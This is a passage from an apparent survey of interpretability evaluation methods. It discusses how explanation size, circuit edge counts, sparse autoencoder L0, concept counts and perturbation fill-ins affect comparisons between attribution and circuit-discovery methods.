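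Span pairs won ten cases with brackets, but in six of them they led the next type by less than one point. The agents' final test used only part of a sample of at most 4,000 inputs. Even with all 4,000, a score of 85 per cent would have a standard error of about 0.6 points if it were a simple accuracy. Sun and colleagues also don't report a run with random words marked, so the results don't show how much of each gain depends on selecting the right words.

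### How much text people need

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, tested explanations of different lengths on people. They built LimitedInk, a selector that can extract a chosen share of a text, and trained a separate version for each length from 10 to 50 per cent. They showed participants only the selected words from 100 film reviews that the model had classified correctly. Ellipses of random length replaced the other words to hide the review's length. Participants guessed whether the full review was positive or negative and rated their confidence.

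For comparison, the researchers selected random spans with the same total number of words as LimitedInk's explanations, split into the average number of pieces LimitedInk used. They assigned people to ten groups, one for each combination of length and selection method within a batch of reviews, so that no participant could piece together a review by seeing it more than once. Of 200 qualified workers, 110 took part and completed 1,169 assignments of five reviews each.

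At 10 per cent of the text, people guessed correctly 61 per cent of the time with LimitedInk's words and 63 per cent with random ones. Longer selections showed a clear difference. These are the F1 scores for negative reviews:

| Share of the review shown | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LimitedInk | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Random spans | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

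The benefit of more text levelled off at around 40 per cent, while earlier studies of the same dataset mostly used 10 to 30 per cent. The gap between the two selections also depends on length. At 10 per cent, LimitedInk's choice of words would appear not to help readers, while at 40 per cent it would lead by 0.10.

The study supports the conclusion that the shortest explanations were no better than random, but not that they were worse. Each condition at 10 per cent had about 585 guesses, so the difference of two percentage points has a standard error of nearly three. Shen and colleagues report a significant difference (p = 0.02), but they tested how often people chose each label, not how often they were right.

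The study used only correctly classified reviews, which also limits what it can show about whether participants understood the model. They could predict the model's label by working out whether the reviewer liked the film. Testing their understanding of the model would have required including reviews that it misclassified.

### Words, sentences and written reasoning

In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether an explanation of one answer helps predict a model's next answer. They made 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a reading dataset in which some questions can't be answered from the passage. Both questions in a pair are about the same passage. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, predicted how the model under study would answer the second question, either with or without seeing an explanation of the first answer.

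Hong and Roth compared explanations that the model wrote itself with explanations from MExGen, which hides parts of a passage and measures the effect on the answer. For the MExGen explanations, they inserted the top-ranked word or sentence into a fixed template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences". The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B as the percentage-point gain in exact matches between the predicted and real answers. In the last column, a smaller model trained on the explanations instead of reading them during the test.

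| Explanation | Average words | Gain, GPT-5-mini | Gain, DeepSeek-R1 | Gain from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked word | 10 | −0.3 | −0.1 | −0.8 |
| Top-ranked sentence | 36 | 16.9 | 3.9 | −1.0 |
| Top-ranked sentence and word | 45 | 8.9 | 3.9 | −1.0 |
| Fluent rewrite of the top-ranked evidence | 31 | 1.7 | 0.6 | −0.7 |
| Explanation written after answering | 26 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| Reasoning written before answering | 31 | 24.0 | 17.9 | 15.3 |

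Length alone can't account for these differences. The rewritten evidence and the model's reasoning both average about 31 words, but with GPT-5-mini the gain was 1.7 points for the evidence and 24.0 for the reasoning. Adding the top-ranked word to the top-ranked sentence nearly halved the gain, even though it made the explanation longer. Going from one sentence to three raised the average gain across three models only from 13.8 to 16.9 points.

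To check whether just any sentence would help, Hong and Roth also used randomly selected ones. These added 4.5 points on average, compared with 16.9 for the top-ranked sentence. The comparison matches the number of sentences but not necessarily the number of words, and Hong and Roth don't report how long the random sentences were.

The top-ranked sentence may also have helped by giving the judge information about the passage rather than about the model. Hong and Roth say the judge sees the passage, but their printed prompts contain only the questions, the first answer and the explanation. If those prompts are complete, a copied sentence gives the judge facts it would otherwise lack. In one example, the copied sentence states that Arthur Woolf invented a way to reduce heating and cooling in 1804 and patented an engine in 1805. The fluent rewrite includes only the patent, so it would not help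 with a question about 1804.

Other results fit this account. One model's reasoning helped the judge predict a different model nearly as well as that model's own reasoning did. When the judge predicted Llama-3, Llama-3's own reasoning added 24.0 points and Qwen's added 22.8. In the training test, where the smaller model could read the passage, top-ranked sentences made almost no difference for any of the three models. That test also differs in other ways, because the smaller model had to learn from the explanations and didn't see them when answering.

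The gain from the top-ranked sentence also depended on the judge, falling from 16.9 points to 3.9 with DeepSeek-R1. Random sentences had gained more than that with GPT-5-mini, but Hong and Roth didn't test them with any other judge, so it's unclear whether the top-ranked sentence still beats a random one when the judge changes.

### Length as part of the explanation

Some researchers argue against removing differences in length. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) studied whether written explanations led people to choose more sustainable options. Explanations that described a benefit or mentioned what other people do were longer because of that content, so adjusting statistically for length would remove part of what the study was testing. The paper instead checked whether the difference in length between two explanations predicted which option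 people chose. It found no clear effect, although the confidence interval was wide.

Cutting explanations to a common length can remove useful content, but if the lengths differ, it is hard to tell whether readers benefited from the content or from having more text. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each extra 100 words in an AI tutor's reply was associated with about 20 per cent lower odds that a confused student showed understanding next. Concrete detail was associated with better understanding after accounting for length.

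The tutoring study didn't assign reply lengths at random, so harder questions may have led to both longer replies and more confusion. The paper calls for experiments that vary length and concrete detail separately. For explanations of predictions, that would mean showing readers each method's output at several lengths, as Shen and colleagues did with one method, and including a random selection at every length.

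## Equal size for circuits, sparse features and concepts

An explanation can also consist of parts of the network. Researchers then count channels, connections, features or concepts instead of words, but size affects the scores in the same way.

*Beyond Output Faithfulness* includes a control for this in image classifiers, whose layers contain channels that respond to different visual patterns. For each image, the researchers zeroed channels one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal hurt the prediction most, until the probability of the predicted label had halved. They then rebuilt the image from the pixels that an explanation method ranked highest, with and without those channels, and divided the average probability without them by the average with them. For the classifier VGG16, this ratio was between 0.34 and 0.42 for 15 of the 16 explanation methods. When they zeroed the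 same number of random channels, it was about 0.995, so the number of missing channels explains almost none of the drop.

The remaining method had a ratio of 0.79. The researchers had optimised it directly for this kind of pixel test, and most of its score didn't depend on the channels behind the original prediction. The random control matches only the number of channels, though. Many of the 512 channels in that layer are probably inactive on any one image, and zeroing an inactive channel changes nothing. Random channels with similar activity would be a stricter control.

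### Counting the edges in a circuit

A circuit is a subset of a network's components, or of the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out a particular task. They represent the network as a graph whose nodes are components such as attention heads and whose edges carry information from one node to another.

A common test task is indirect object identification, where a language model must complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". To test a circuit, researchers keep the values on its edges and replace those on all other edges, often with values from a counterfactual text that has a different right answer.

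*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that find circuits, uses edges as the common unit of size. Including a node counts as including all of its outgoing edges. If a circuit includes only some of the numbers that a node outputs, each outgoing edge counts as that fraction of an edge. For example, if the circuit includes 192 of a node's 768 numbers, each edge counts as a quarter.

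This puts methods that select nodes or edges on one scale, but it favours the edge methods. A node method can't include one useful edge without counting all the others from the same node towards its size, much as a span method has to use part of its allowed size on minor words.

Even the number of edges depends on how researchers draw the graph. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) merges some edges before counting them, so a budget of 20 edges in GPT-2 corresponds to 32 in the underlying graph.

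### Faithfulness across circuit sizes

Write m for the difference between the model's scores for the original text's right answer and the counterfactual text's right answer. Mueller and colleagues define the faithfulness of a circuit C in a network N as:

f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

This has the same form as the normalised score retention in *ICE*, except that ∅ is the empty circuit, with every edge replaced, instead of an empty text. Faithfulness can exceed 1 when the circuit leaves out components that work against the right answer.

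Most methods score the edges and keep those above a threshold, so the threshold determines the size. To keep that choice from deciding the comparison, Mueller and colleagues combine the results for many sizes:

1. Find a circuit with at most 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 per cent of the edges.
2. Calculate f for each of the ten circuits.
3. Join the results with straight lines and measure two areas.

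With k as the share of edges in circuit C_k, the areas are:

- integrated circuit performance ratio: CPR = ∫ f(C_k) dk, from k = 0 to 1
- integrated circuit-model distance: CMD = ∫ |1 − f(C_k)| dk, from k = 0 to 1

CPR rewards methods for finding components that help with the task, and higher values are better. CMD rewards methods for reproducing the model's behaviour, including the parts that hurt performance, and its best value is 0. A circuit with f = 1.2 therefore raises CPR but counts as an error of 0.2 in CMD.

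CMD can also be read roughly as a size. If faithfulness jumped from 0 to 1 once a circuit had 3 per cent of the edges, CMD would be 0.03. But a constant error of 0.03 at every size would give the same score.

The table averages the published CMD scores over the 11 combinations of task and language model that all these methods completed. The last column gives the probability that a method scores a true edge above a false one, measured on a separate model that the researchers trained to contain a known circuit.

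| Method | How it scores | Average CMD (lower is better) | Known circuit (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | Estimates each edge's effect from gradients averaged between the two texts | 0.07 | 0.71 |
| EAP | Estimates each edge's effect from one gradient | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-activations | Like EAP-IG-inputs, but averages between internal states | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| EAP, mean replacement | Like EAP, but replaces values with averages | 0.19 | 0.78 |
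| NAP-IG | Estimates each node's effect from averaged gradients | 0.32 | 0.62 |
| NAP | Estimates each node's effect from one gradient | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| IFR | Looks for similar vectors at the two ends of an edge | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Random | Gives every edge a random score | 0.72 | 0.44 |

The top three methods are far ahead of the node methods, but the order among the three could easily change. EAP-IG-activations matched or beat the other two in seven of the 11 combinations and fell behind on average mainly because of two sets of science questions with Llama-3.1. Mueller and colleagues rank EAP-IG-inputs first on both CMD and CPR.

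On the known circuit, EAP-IG-inputs only ties with IFR, which did worse than random on CMD in three of the 11 combinations. This result comes from a single model, and random scores got 0.44 instead of the expected 0.50, so small differences in that column mean little. Still, a method can preserve the model's behaviour without ranking the right edges highest.

The areas also give small circuits little weight. Seven of the ten sizes are at or below 10 per cent of the edges, but that range makes up only a tenth of the area, while circuits with more than half of the edges make up half of it. If one method needs 0.1 per cent of the edges and another needs 1 per cent, their CMD scores differ by only about 0.01, although the second circuit is ten times as large and much harder to study. ERASER's average over input sizes instead favours short explanations.

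The area score has become a standard for later work. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) used it to compare new methods of finding circuits. Combining several methods worked particularly well, as did dropping components whose effects were unstable.

### One size, or one level of faithfulness

Other researchers still report a single size. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives its main results at 5 per cent of the edges and adds a sweep over sizes. In GPT-2, a circuit that EAP found using one order of the names had a faithfulness of −0.12 on that order and 0.20 on another. A result at one size can't show whether a circuit with more edges would still score lower on the order used to find it.

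Comparisons that fix faithfulness and measure size can also give different results at different faithfulness levels. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares an ordinary model with a robust one, which had extra training on deliberately disturbed inputs. On indirect object identification, the ordinary model needed fewer edges to reach 70 per cent faithfulness, and the two models tied at 80 and 85 per cent. At 90 per cent, the robust model needed 1,000 edges and the ordinary model needed 4,000. At 95 per cent, the robust model needed 2,000 and the ordinary model needed 16,000.

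The area under the same curves favoured the ordinary model. The paper argues that below 85 per cent neither subset reproduces the behaviour well enough to count as a circuit, which would make the robust model's circuit the smaller one. This is reasonable, but the conclusion depends on where the researchers set the threshold. The ties may also come from the widely spaced sizes they tested.

### Random circuits of the same size

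Random circuits of equal size serve the same purpose as an equal number of random words, and circuits that researchers have searched for usually beat them easily. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of 75 circuits beat all 100 random sets with the same number of edges. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, the random control has as many edges as the smallest tested circuit that reached 85 per cent faithfulness. The circuit beat this control by 85.6 to 93.5 percentage points in four language models, so the random edges preserved almost nothing.

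Random edges are a weak baseline, however, because they may not connect the input to the output. If a control keeps 1 per cent of the edges at random, any given path of three edges has a one-in-a-million chance of surviving. As with random spans, a fairer control matches the circuit's shape as well as its size.

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built such controls by adding random paths from input to output until they had at least the required number of edges. They tested four circuits that other researchers had found in language models:

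- indirect object identification
- greater-than, which completes "The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19" with a later year
- induction, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text
- docstring, which predicts the next variable name in a description of computer code

One test checks whether knocking out the circuit changes the model's behaviour more than knocking out a random circuit of the same size. Shi and colleagues drew 100 random circuits and required evidence that the change was larger for the real circuit than for at least 90 per cent of all possible draws. At their significance level of 5 per cent, the real circuit has to produce the larger change in at least 96 of the 100 comparisons.

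| Where the random circuits came from | Circuits that passed | Circuit that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Edges outside the circuit | 4 of 4 | None |
| The whole model | 3 of 4 | Docstring |

Random circuits from the whole model can include edges from the circuit under test. If removing any one of those edges ruins performance on the task, removing a random circuit that contains one does about as much damage as removing the real circuit. Docstring's failure therefore doesn't necessarily mean its circuit is unimportant.

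Another weakness of the knockout test is that knocking out more of the model doesn't always do more damage. For indirect object identification and greater-than, knocking out the entire model had less effect than knocking out the circuit alone when the replacement values came from an altered text, but not when they were set to zero. With values from an altered text, knocking out everything amounts to running the model normally on that text, while knocking out only the circuit mixes signals from two texts. This mixture can push the output further from the original than the altered text does.

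Shi and colleagues also tested each circuit with the rest of the model removed, and compared its faithfulness with that of random circuits of many sizes. The circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than were more faithful than random circuits containing 90 per cent of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 30 per cent of the edges.

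A circuit can beat random circuits and still contain unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about half of the greater-than circuit's edges and about a fifth of the indirect object identification circuit's edges with little loss of faithfulness. They list the docstring circuit as having no unnecessary edges in their main results, but report in their appendix that fewer than half of its edges made a significant difference. Matching a control to the published size of such a circuit therefore counts the unnecessary edges too.

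Faithfulness is also an unreliable way to choose between two real circuits of equal size. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compares circuits of the same size from the same method, and checks whether the more faithful one also behaves better in separate tests. In one set of circuits found by EAP-IG, the more faithful circuit behaved worse in 24.4 per cent of comparisons when the replacement values came from other texts. With average values, the figure was 46.2 per cent, so choosing the more faithful circuit was little better than choosing at random.

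### Active features in sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder approximates a model's internal state as a sum of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Researchers train it to reconstruct that state closely while keeping most features inactive, hoping that each feature corresponds to one recognisable idea.

The usual unit of size is L0, the average number of active features per token. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, with dictionaries of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 features and L0 from 20 to 1,000. They recommend comparing designs at several values of L0 between 20 and 200, because many scores rise or fall with L0 whatever the design. A design tested only at a favourable L0 could look like an improvement when its better score is due only to that choice of L0.

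The ranking changes with L0. Below an L0 of 100, the designs differed clearly in how well they preserved the model's predictions, with BatchTopK first and the traditional ReLU design last, but between 100 and 500 most were about equal. Matryoshka, a design that learns broad and narrow features together, did best on five of the eight measures at typical L0 values but was often no longer best above 200. ReLU did best above 200 on the test of recognising a concept from a single feature.

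Two methods can also have the same average size but differ on individual tokens. TopK activates the same number of features for every token, while BatchTopK applies its limit to a whole batch and can use more features on some tokens than others. Comparing them at an L0 of 50 therefore matches their average size, as Bastings and colleagues did for selected words.

Some tests also require researchers to choose how many features to switch off. In one, a classifier meant to recognise professions has also learned to rely on gender, and the researchers switch off a fixed number of gender-related features. Most designs did worse as their dictionaries grew. Karvonen and colleagues still saw this decline when they varied the number to check whether it arose only because a fixed number is a smaller share of a larger dictionary. They suspect that large dictionaries split one concept across many features.

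### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built random controls with the same dictionary size and the same target L0 as the trained autoencoders. They couldn't simply pick features at random, as one does with words, because an autoencoder has two parts to learn. The encoder decides when each feature is active, and the decoder sets the direction that the feature adds to the reconstruction. Each control restricts one part and trains the rest:

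- Frozen decoder: the directions stay random.
- Frozen encoder: the patterns that activate each feature stay random, apart from a learned threshold.
- Soft-frozen decoder: the directions can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

The soft-frozen control nearly matched full training. It scored 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability (whether a language model could describe when a feature is active), 0.69 against 0.72 for recognising concepts from a single feature, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. But this control is less random than it sounds, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some other direction, which leaves considerable room for learning.

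Results for the fully frozen controls are more mixed. At an L0 of 160, a trained JumpReLU autoencoder explained 85 per cent of the variance in the model's internal states, against 58 per cent with a frozen decoder and 60 per cent with a frozen encoder. For editing facts, BatchTopK scored at least 0.72 with full training and at most 0.62 with a frozen decoder. For recognising concepts at an L0 of 225, both versions scored 0.70. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that, among tens of thousands of features, some will match any concept by chance. Reconstruction and editing therefore distinguish learned directions from random ones, but recognising concepts from single features hardly does.

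A design of the correct size can still miss most of the correct features. Korznikov and colleagues created artificial data from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time, and gave four designs exactly that dictionary size and L0. When some features were much more common than others, all four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, and TopK recovered 43 per cent.

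Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, found a related problem using more realistic artificial data. Autoencoders that chose their active features by matching pursuit, a more flexible procedure, reconstructed the data better without learning the true features. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data better at an equal L0 by combining the wrong features more effectively.

### Equal counts and unequal descriptions

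L0 counts the active features but not how many features there were to choose from. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme case of an infinitely large dictionary with a separate entry for every internal state. It could reconstruct everything perfectly with an L0 of 1 while explaining nothing.

Description length, the number of bits needed to write down which features are active and how strongly, accounts for this. Identifying one feature in a dictionary of D takes log₂ D bits, and recording its strength takes a further B bits, so L0 features take at most:

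description length = L0 × (log₂ D + B)

The table uses B = 7, the value in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024).

| Dictionary size | Bits to identify one feature | Bits for 50 active features | Features that fit into 950 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 12 | 950 | 50 |
| 65,536 | 16 | 1,150 | 41 |
| 1,048,576 | 20 | 1,350 | 35 |

At an equal L0 of 50, the largest dictionary's description is 42 per cent longer than the smallest one's. To match the smallest one's description length, the largest dictionary can use only 35 features. A large dictionary that wins at equal L0 could therefore lose when description lengths are matched.

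*Interpretability as Compression* reports that describing GPT-2's internal state with a sparse autoencoder takes 1,405 bits per token, compared with 5,376 bits for writing out all 768 numbers at the same precision. It also considers a dictionary with one entry for every possible text of 128 tokens. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so this dictionary would have 50,257¹²⁸ entries, and identifying one would take about 2,000 bits. The dictionary is the simplest possible explanation by L0, but its description is longer than the ordinary autoencoder's.

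The same measure can compare features of different kinds. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) groups directions into blocks, so that identifying one block activates several directions at once. The paper compares blocks with single directions by the bits each needs to describe an image model's internal states with the same level of error, since counting blocks would favour the block design and counting directions would ignore the bits it saves. Blocks needed fewer bits than single directions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four directions needed the fewest.

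These figures leave out the dictionary itself, which a reader also has to learn. *On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) penalizes every dictionary entry used anywhere in the data, as well as the remaining error and the active features. Fewer bits also don't guarantee an easier explanation, because a large dictionary's features may be more specific and have clearer labels. Korznikov and colleagues matched both L0 and dictionary size, which avoids having to decide how much weight to give each.

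### Effective concepts in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model scores an image for a set of named concepts, such as "red beak", and then predicts the label from those scores alone. Its final layer has a weight for each class-concept pair, and the concepts with non-zero weights for a class serve as the explanation.

High accuracy seems to show that the concepts are informative, but meaningless concepts can also produce it. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, analysed a model whose concept scores are random mixtures of the d numbers in the image's internal representation. They proved that a linear final layer on k such concepts can imitate any linear classifier on the original numbers, with an expected squared error of at most:

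- λ × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖², if k is less than d
- 0, if k is at least d

Here w is the original classifier's set of weights, and λ measures how widely the representation varies. If the representation has 1,000 numbers, 250 random concepts reduce the limit by a quarter, and 1,000 reduce it to zero. The final layer can then undo the random mixing and recover everything in the representation.

Srivastava and colleagues therefore limit the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of non-zero weights per class. For C classes and k concepts, with W_ij as the weight of concept j for class i:

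NEC = (1/C) × the number of weights W_ij that are not zero

They compare models at an NEC of 5, small enough for a person to inspect easily, and also average the accuracy across NECs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. To reach a target NEC, they train the final layer with a penalty on its weights, relax the penalty until the NEC is close to the target, and then remove the smallest remaining weights.

The table gives accuracy in per cent. LF-CBM is an earlier method. VLG-CBM is the paper's own method, and it uses an object detector to check that the concepts appear in the training images. CUB is a set of bird photographs, and the network in brackets supplies the image's internal representation.

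| Dataset | Random concepts, NEC 5 | Random concepts, average | LF-CBM, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, NEC 5 | VLG-CBM, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (CLIP) | 67.6 | 77.5 | 84.1 | 88.6 | 88.6 |
| CIFAR-100 (CLIP) | 29.5 | 47.2 | 56.5 | 65.7 | 66.5 |
| ImageNet (CLIP) | 18.0 | 39.6 | 52.9 | 59.7 | 62.7 |
| CUB (CLIP) | 25.4 | 40.1 | 31.4 | 60.4 | 66.0 |
| CUB (ResNet-18) | 68.9 | 73.4 | 53.5 | 75.8 | 75.8 |
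| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 41.5 | 62.0 | 60.3 | 73.2 | 74.0 |

A low NEC usually makes random concepts easier to distinguish from meaningful ones. On ImageNet with CLIP, the averages imply that random concepts reached about 44 per cent accuracy at an NEC of 10 to 30, but fell to 18 per cent at an NEC of 5. VLG-CBM's lead over them grew from about 19 points to 42.

The exception is CUB with ResNet-18, where random concepts still reached 68.9 per cent accuracy at an NEC of 5, only seven points below VLG-CBM and 15 points above LF-CBM. ResNet-18's representation may already separate the bird species so well that a few random mixtures are enough to classify them. Limiting the number of concepts to five therefore doesn't make accuracy trustworthy by itself, and each dataset and network needs its own random control.

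Like L0, NEC doesn't account for how many concepts the model could choose from. Another method, LM4CV, connects every class to every concept, so Srivastava and colleagues could reach an NEC of 5 only by giving it five concepts in total. On CUB with CLIP, LM4CV's accuracy was 3.6 per cent, against 25.4 per cent for the random control, which could use a different five concepts for each species from a pool of 512. Much of that gap probably comes from the size of the pool, not the quality of the concepts.

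Later studies still use NEC, but not always with a low limit. *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) compares methods at an average NEC of about 30, where random concepts are harder to tell from meaningful ones. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) takes its concepts from the features of a sparse autoencoder and controls size with a generalised version of NEC called the number of contributing concepts.

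Training a model to use few concepts is different from displaying the top few concepts of a model that uses many. Srivastava and colleagues tested this on CUB by keeping only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 0.12 per cent of predictions for VLG-CBM, which they had trained at an NEC of 5. It changed 49 per cent for LF-CBM, 81 per cent for LaBo and 98 per cent for LM4CV, which were trained without such a limit. A five-concept list from one of these three models is as short as VLG-CBM's, but it leaves out concepts that often decide the prediction.

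## How protocol choices reorder the methods

Two studies can both match explanation sizes and still rank the same methods differently if they chose different common sizes or used different perturbation operators to remove the rest of the input. To find out which choice is responsible, an experiment has to change one and keep the others fixed. Few experiments have done this for size, but many more have done it for the perturbation operator, especially with images.

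### Changing only the size

*ICE* provides the most direct evidence on size for text. It repeated its test against matched random explanations at five sizes, measured as the share of tokens kept, using German and French sentiment data. The table gives the win rates in per cent for two language models, GPT-2 and LFM2.

| Model and language | Method | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
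| GPT-2, German | Attention | 47.2 | 52.7 | 57.0 | 61.7 | 66.6 |
| | Gradient | 54.5 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 47.1 | 42.0 |
| LFM2, German | Attention | 42.2 | 52.3 | 46.1 | 49.3 | 55.2 |
| | Gradient | 50.9 | 47.0 | 51.1 | 52.1 | 55.9 |
| GPT-2, French | Attention | 48.1 | 49.0 | 48.2 | 47.6 | 47.7 |
| | Gradient | 48.7 | 49.6 | 49.8 | 49.2 | 50.2 |
| LFM2, French | Attention | 76.6 | 64.0 | 66.2 | 77.1 | 79.1 |
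| | Gradient | 60.2 | 66.9 | 71.8 | 75.3 | 78.1 |

For GPT-2 on German, gradient leads by 7.3 points at an explanation size of 10 per cent, but attention leads at every larger size and is 24.6 points ahead at 50 per cent. The curves also cross for LFM2, where the lead changes twice in each language. Longer explanations have no automatic advantage, because each one is compared with random sets of the same size.

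Some of these changes could be noise. Basu and Chakraborty's confidence intervals extend about five points either side, so two win rates need to differ by roughly seven points to be distinguishable from noise. The German reversal for GPT-2 is large enough, narrowly at 10 per cent and easily at 50. For LFM2 on German, only gradient's lead at 10 per cent is large enough, so the leading method may not have changed.

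More seriously, the sweep disagrees with the paper's main results. At 20 per cent, GPT-2's attention has a win rate of 49.0 on French in the sweep but 15.8 in the main results, and its gradient has 46.2 on German in the sweep but 34.2 in the main results. The paper doesn't explain either difference, and both are too large to be sampling error, so the sweep is weak evidence on its own. The order of the methods is more consistent than the scores. At 20 per cent, attention is ahead for GPT-2 on German and gradient is ahead for LFM2 on French in both sets of results.

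Basu and Chakraborty use an explanation size of 20 per cent for their main experiments and describe it as a middle ground. With LFM2, however, the method that leads at 20 per cent loses at most other sizes. Attention leads on German only at 20 per cent, and gradient leads on French only at 20 and 30 per cent.

Size can matter in the same way for images. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review of explanation methods, removed pixels in the order given by each of three methods. With Integrated Gradients, the network's output fell by far the fastest at first and then levelled off, so a test that stops early favours this method more than a longer test does.

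### Changing the operator or the prompt

*ICE* also compares two operators at a fixed size of 20 per cent. Deletion removes the other 80 per cent of the tokens. Replacement swaps them for stretches of text from other examples, after filtering out words that would reveal a label.

For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, switching from deletion to replacement lowered attention's win rate from 86.4 to 42.6 per cent, while gradient's barely changed, from 83.7 to 83.4 per cent. Attention went from leading gradient by 2.7 points to trailing it by 40.8. Of the seven models tested on this dataset, Llama-3.2 had the highest attention win rate with deletion and the lowest with replacement.

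This is an extreme case. Across the 21 combinations of model and short-text dataset, attention's median gap between the two operators was 1.7 points, and Qwen's win rates on e-SNLI were almost identical, at 77.3 and 77.5 per cent. The direction of the gap also varies. Deletion usually gave higher win rates on short texts, but on IMDB's long reviews, attention's win rate for Llama-3.2 was 71.3 per cent with deletion and 91.8 per cent with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly degraded text.

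The deletion operator tests whether the chosen words support the prediction on their own, while the replacement operator tests whether they still support it when surrounded by unrelated text, some of which may point to another label. A method could therefore do well on one test and badly on the other without either result being wrong.

Switching from deletion to masking, which replaces removed tokens with a placeholder, also reversed the order of two methods. On 100 SST-2 texts with GPT-2, attention had a higher win rate than gradient with deletion (59.8 per cent to 52.8) but a lower one with masking (12.9 to 22.0). Basu and Chakraborty say masking makes this kind of model produce degenerate outputs. If many masked texts gave the same output, ties would also lower the win rates.

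Even the wording of the prompt can change the order. With GPT-2 on SST-2, attention led by 10.7 points with one prompt and trailed by 11.8 with another. On e-SNLI, it ranged from 71.5 points ahead to 2.7 behind. GPT-2 was right on only 31 to 34 per cent of the e-SNLI examples, about the rate expected from guessing among three labels. We probably can't learn much about how the methods would perform on a capable model by ranking them on one that can't do the task.

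### What replaces a missing pixel

Most image classifiers need a value for every pixel, so a tester who removes some has to fill the gaps with something such as black, blur or noise. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) tried 11 fill-ins on a ResNet-50 classifier with more than 15 explanation methods. In the deletion test, which replaces the most important pixels first, the order of the methods changed so much with the fill-in that a tester could pick one to favour a particular method.

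They show that this can happen even with a model that just multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose pixel A has a weight of 3 and a value of 0.1, and pixel B has a weight of 1 and a value of 0.9. The output is 1.2. The plain gradient ranks pixels by weight and puts A first, while gradient × input ranks them by weight times value and puts B first. Each method then changes one pixel:

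| Fill-in | Fall after changing A | Fall after changing B | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the value with zero | 0.3 | 0.9 | Gradient × input |
| Add noise that lowers the value by 0.5 on average | 1.5 | 0.5 | Plain gradient |

The effect of removing a pixel depends on its weight and value if it is replaced with zero, but only on its weight if noise is added. Picard and colleagues prove that zeros favour gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and two methods that hide parts of the image. They also state that noise between 0 and 1 favours the plain gradient, but this seems to be a sign error. Such noise brightens pixels, which raises the output wherever the weight is positive, so the plain gradient's order would give the worst score. Noise that darkens pixels gives the result they describe. The best ranking depends on the fill-in whichever sign is used.

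Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, searched for settings that would favour a chosen method. They combined three fill-ins, three step sizes and two ways of handling the scale of the scores, which makes 18 settings, all common in published work. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, changing the fill-in from noise to blur moved layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) from last place to first. LRP passes the output score backwards through the network. On a set of small chest X-rays, they found winning settings for each of the three methods, but on ImageNet photographs the plain gradient stayed first in every setting they reported.

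Some rankings stay the same when the fill-in changes. In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) scored three methods on one classifier, using noise, zeros and blur in turn as the fill-in. Their own method, Ra-NEM, came first each time, followed by RISE, which hides random parts of an image, and then Integrated Gradients. Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrank from 0.20 with zeros to 0.06 with blur.

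That stability arises partly because Møller and colleagues trained Ra-NEM to do well on this kind of test with the same three types of fill-in. It also didn't hold for every classifier. Ra-NEM came first on three of the four they tested and fifth on VGG16, where RISE came first.

*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) recommends using several fill-ins for a fair comparison. *Learn to Rank* (2026) does this by averaging every score over black, the mean colour and blur. Averaging keeps one fill-in from determining the result, but it can hide a change in the order of the methods from one fill-in to another, so the separate scores are worth reporting too.

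### Which end to start from

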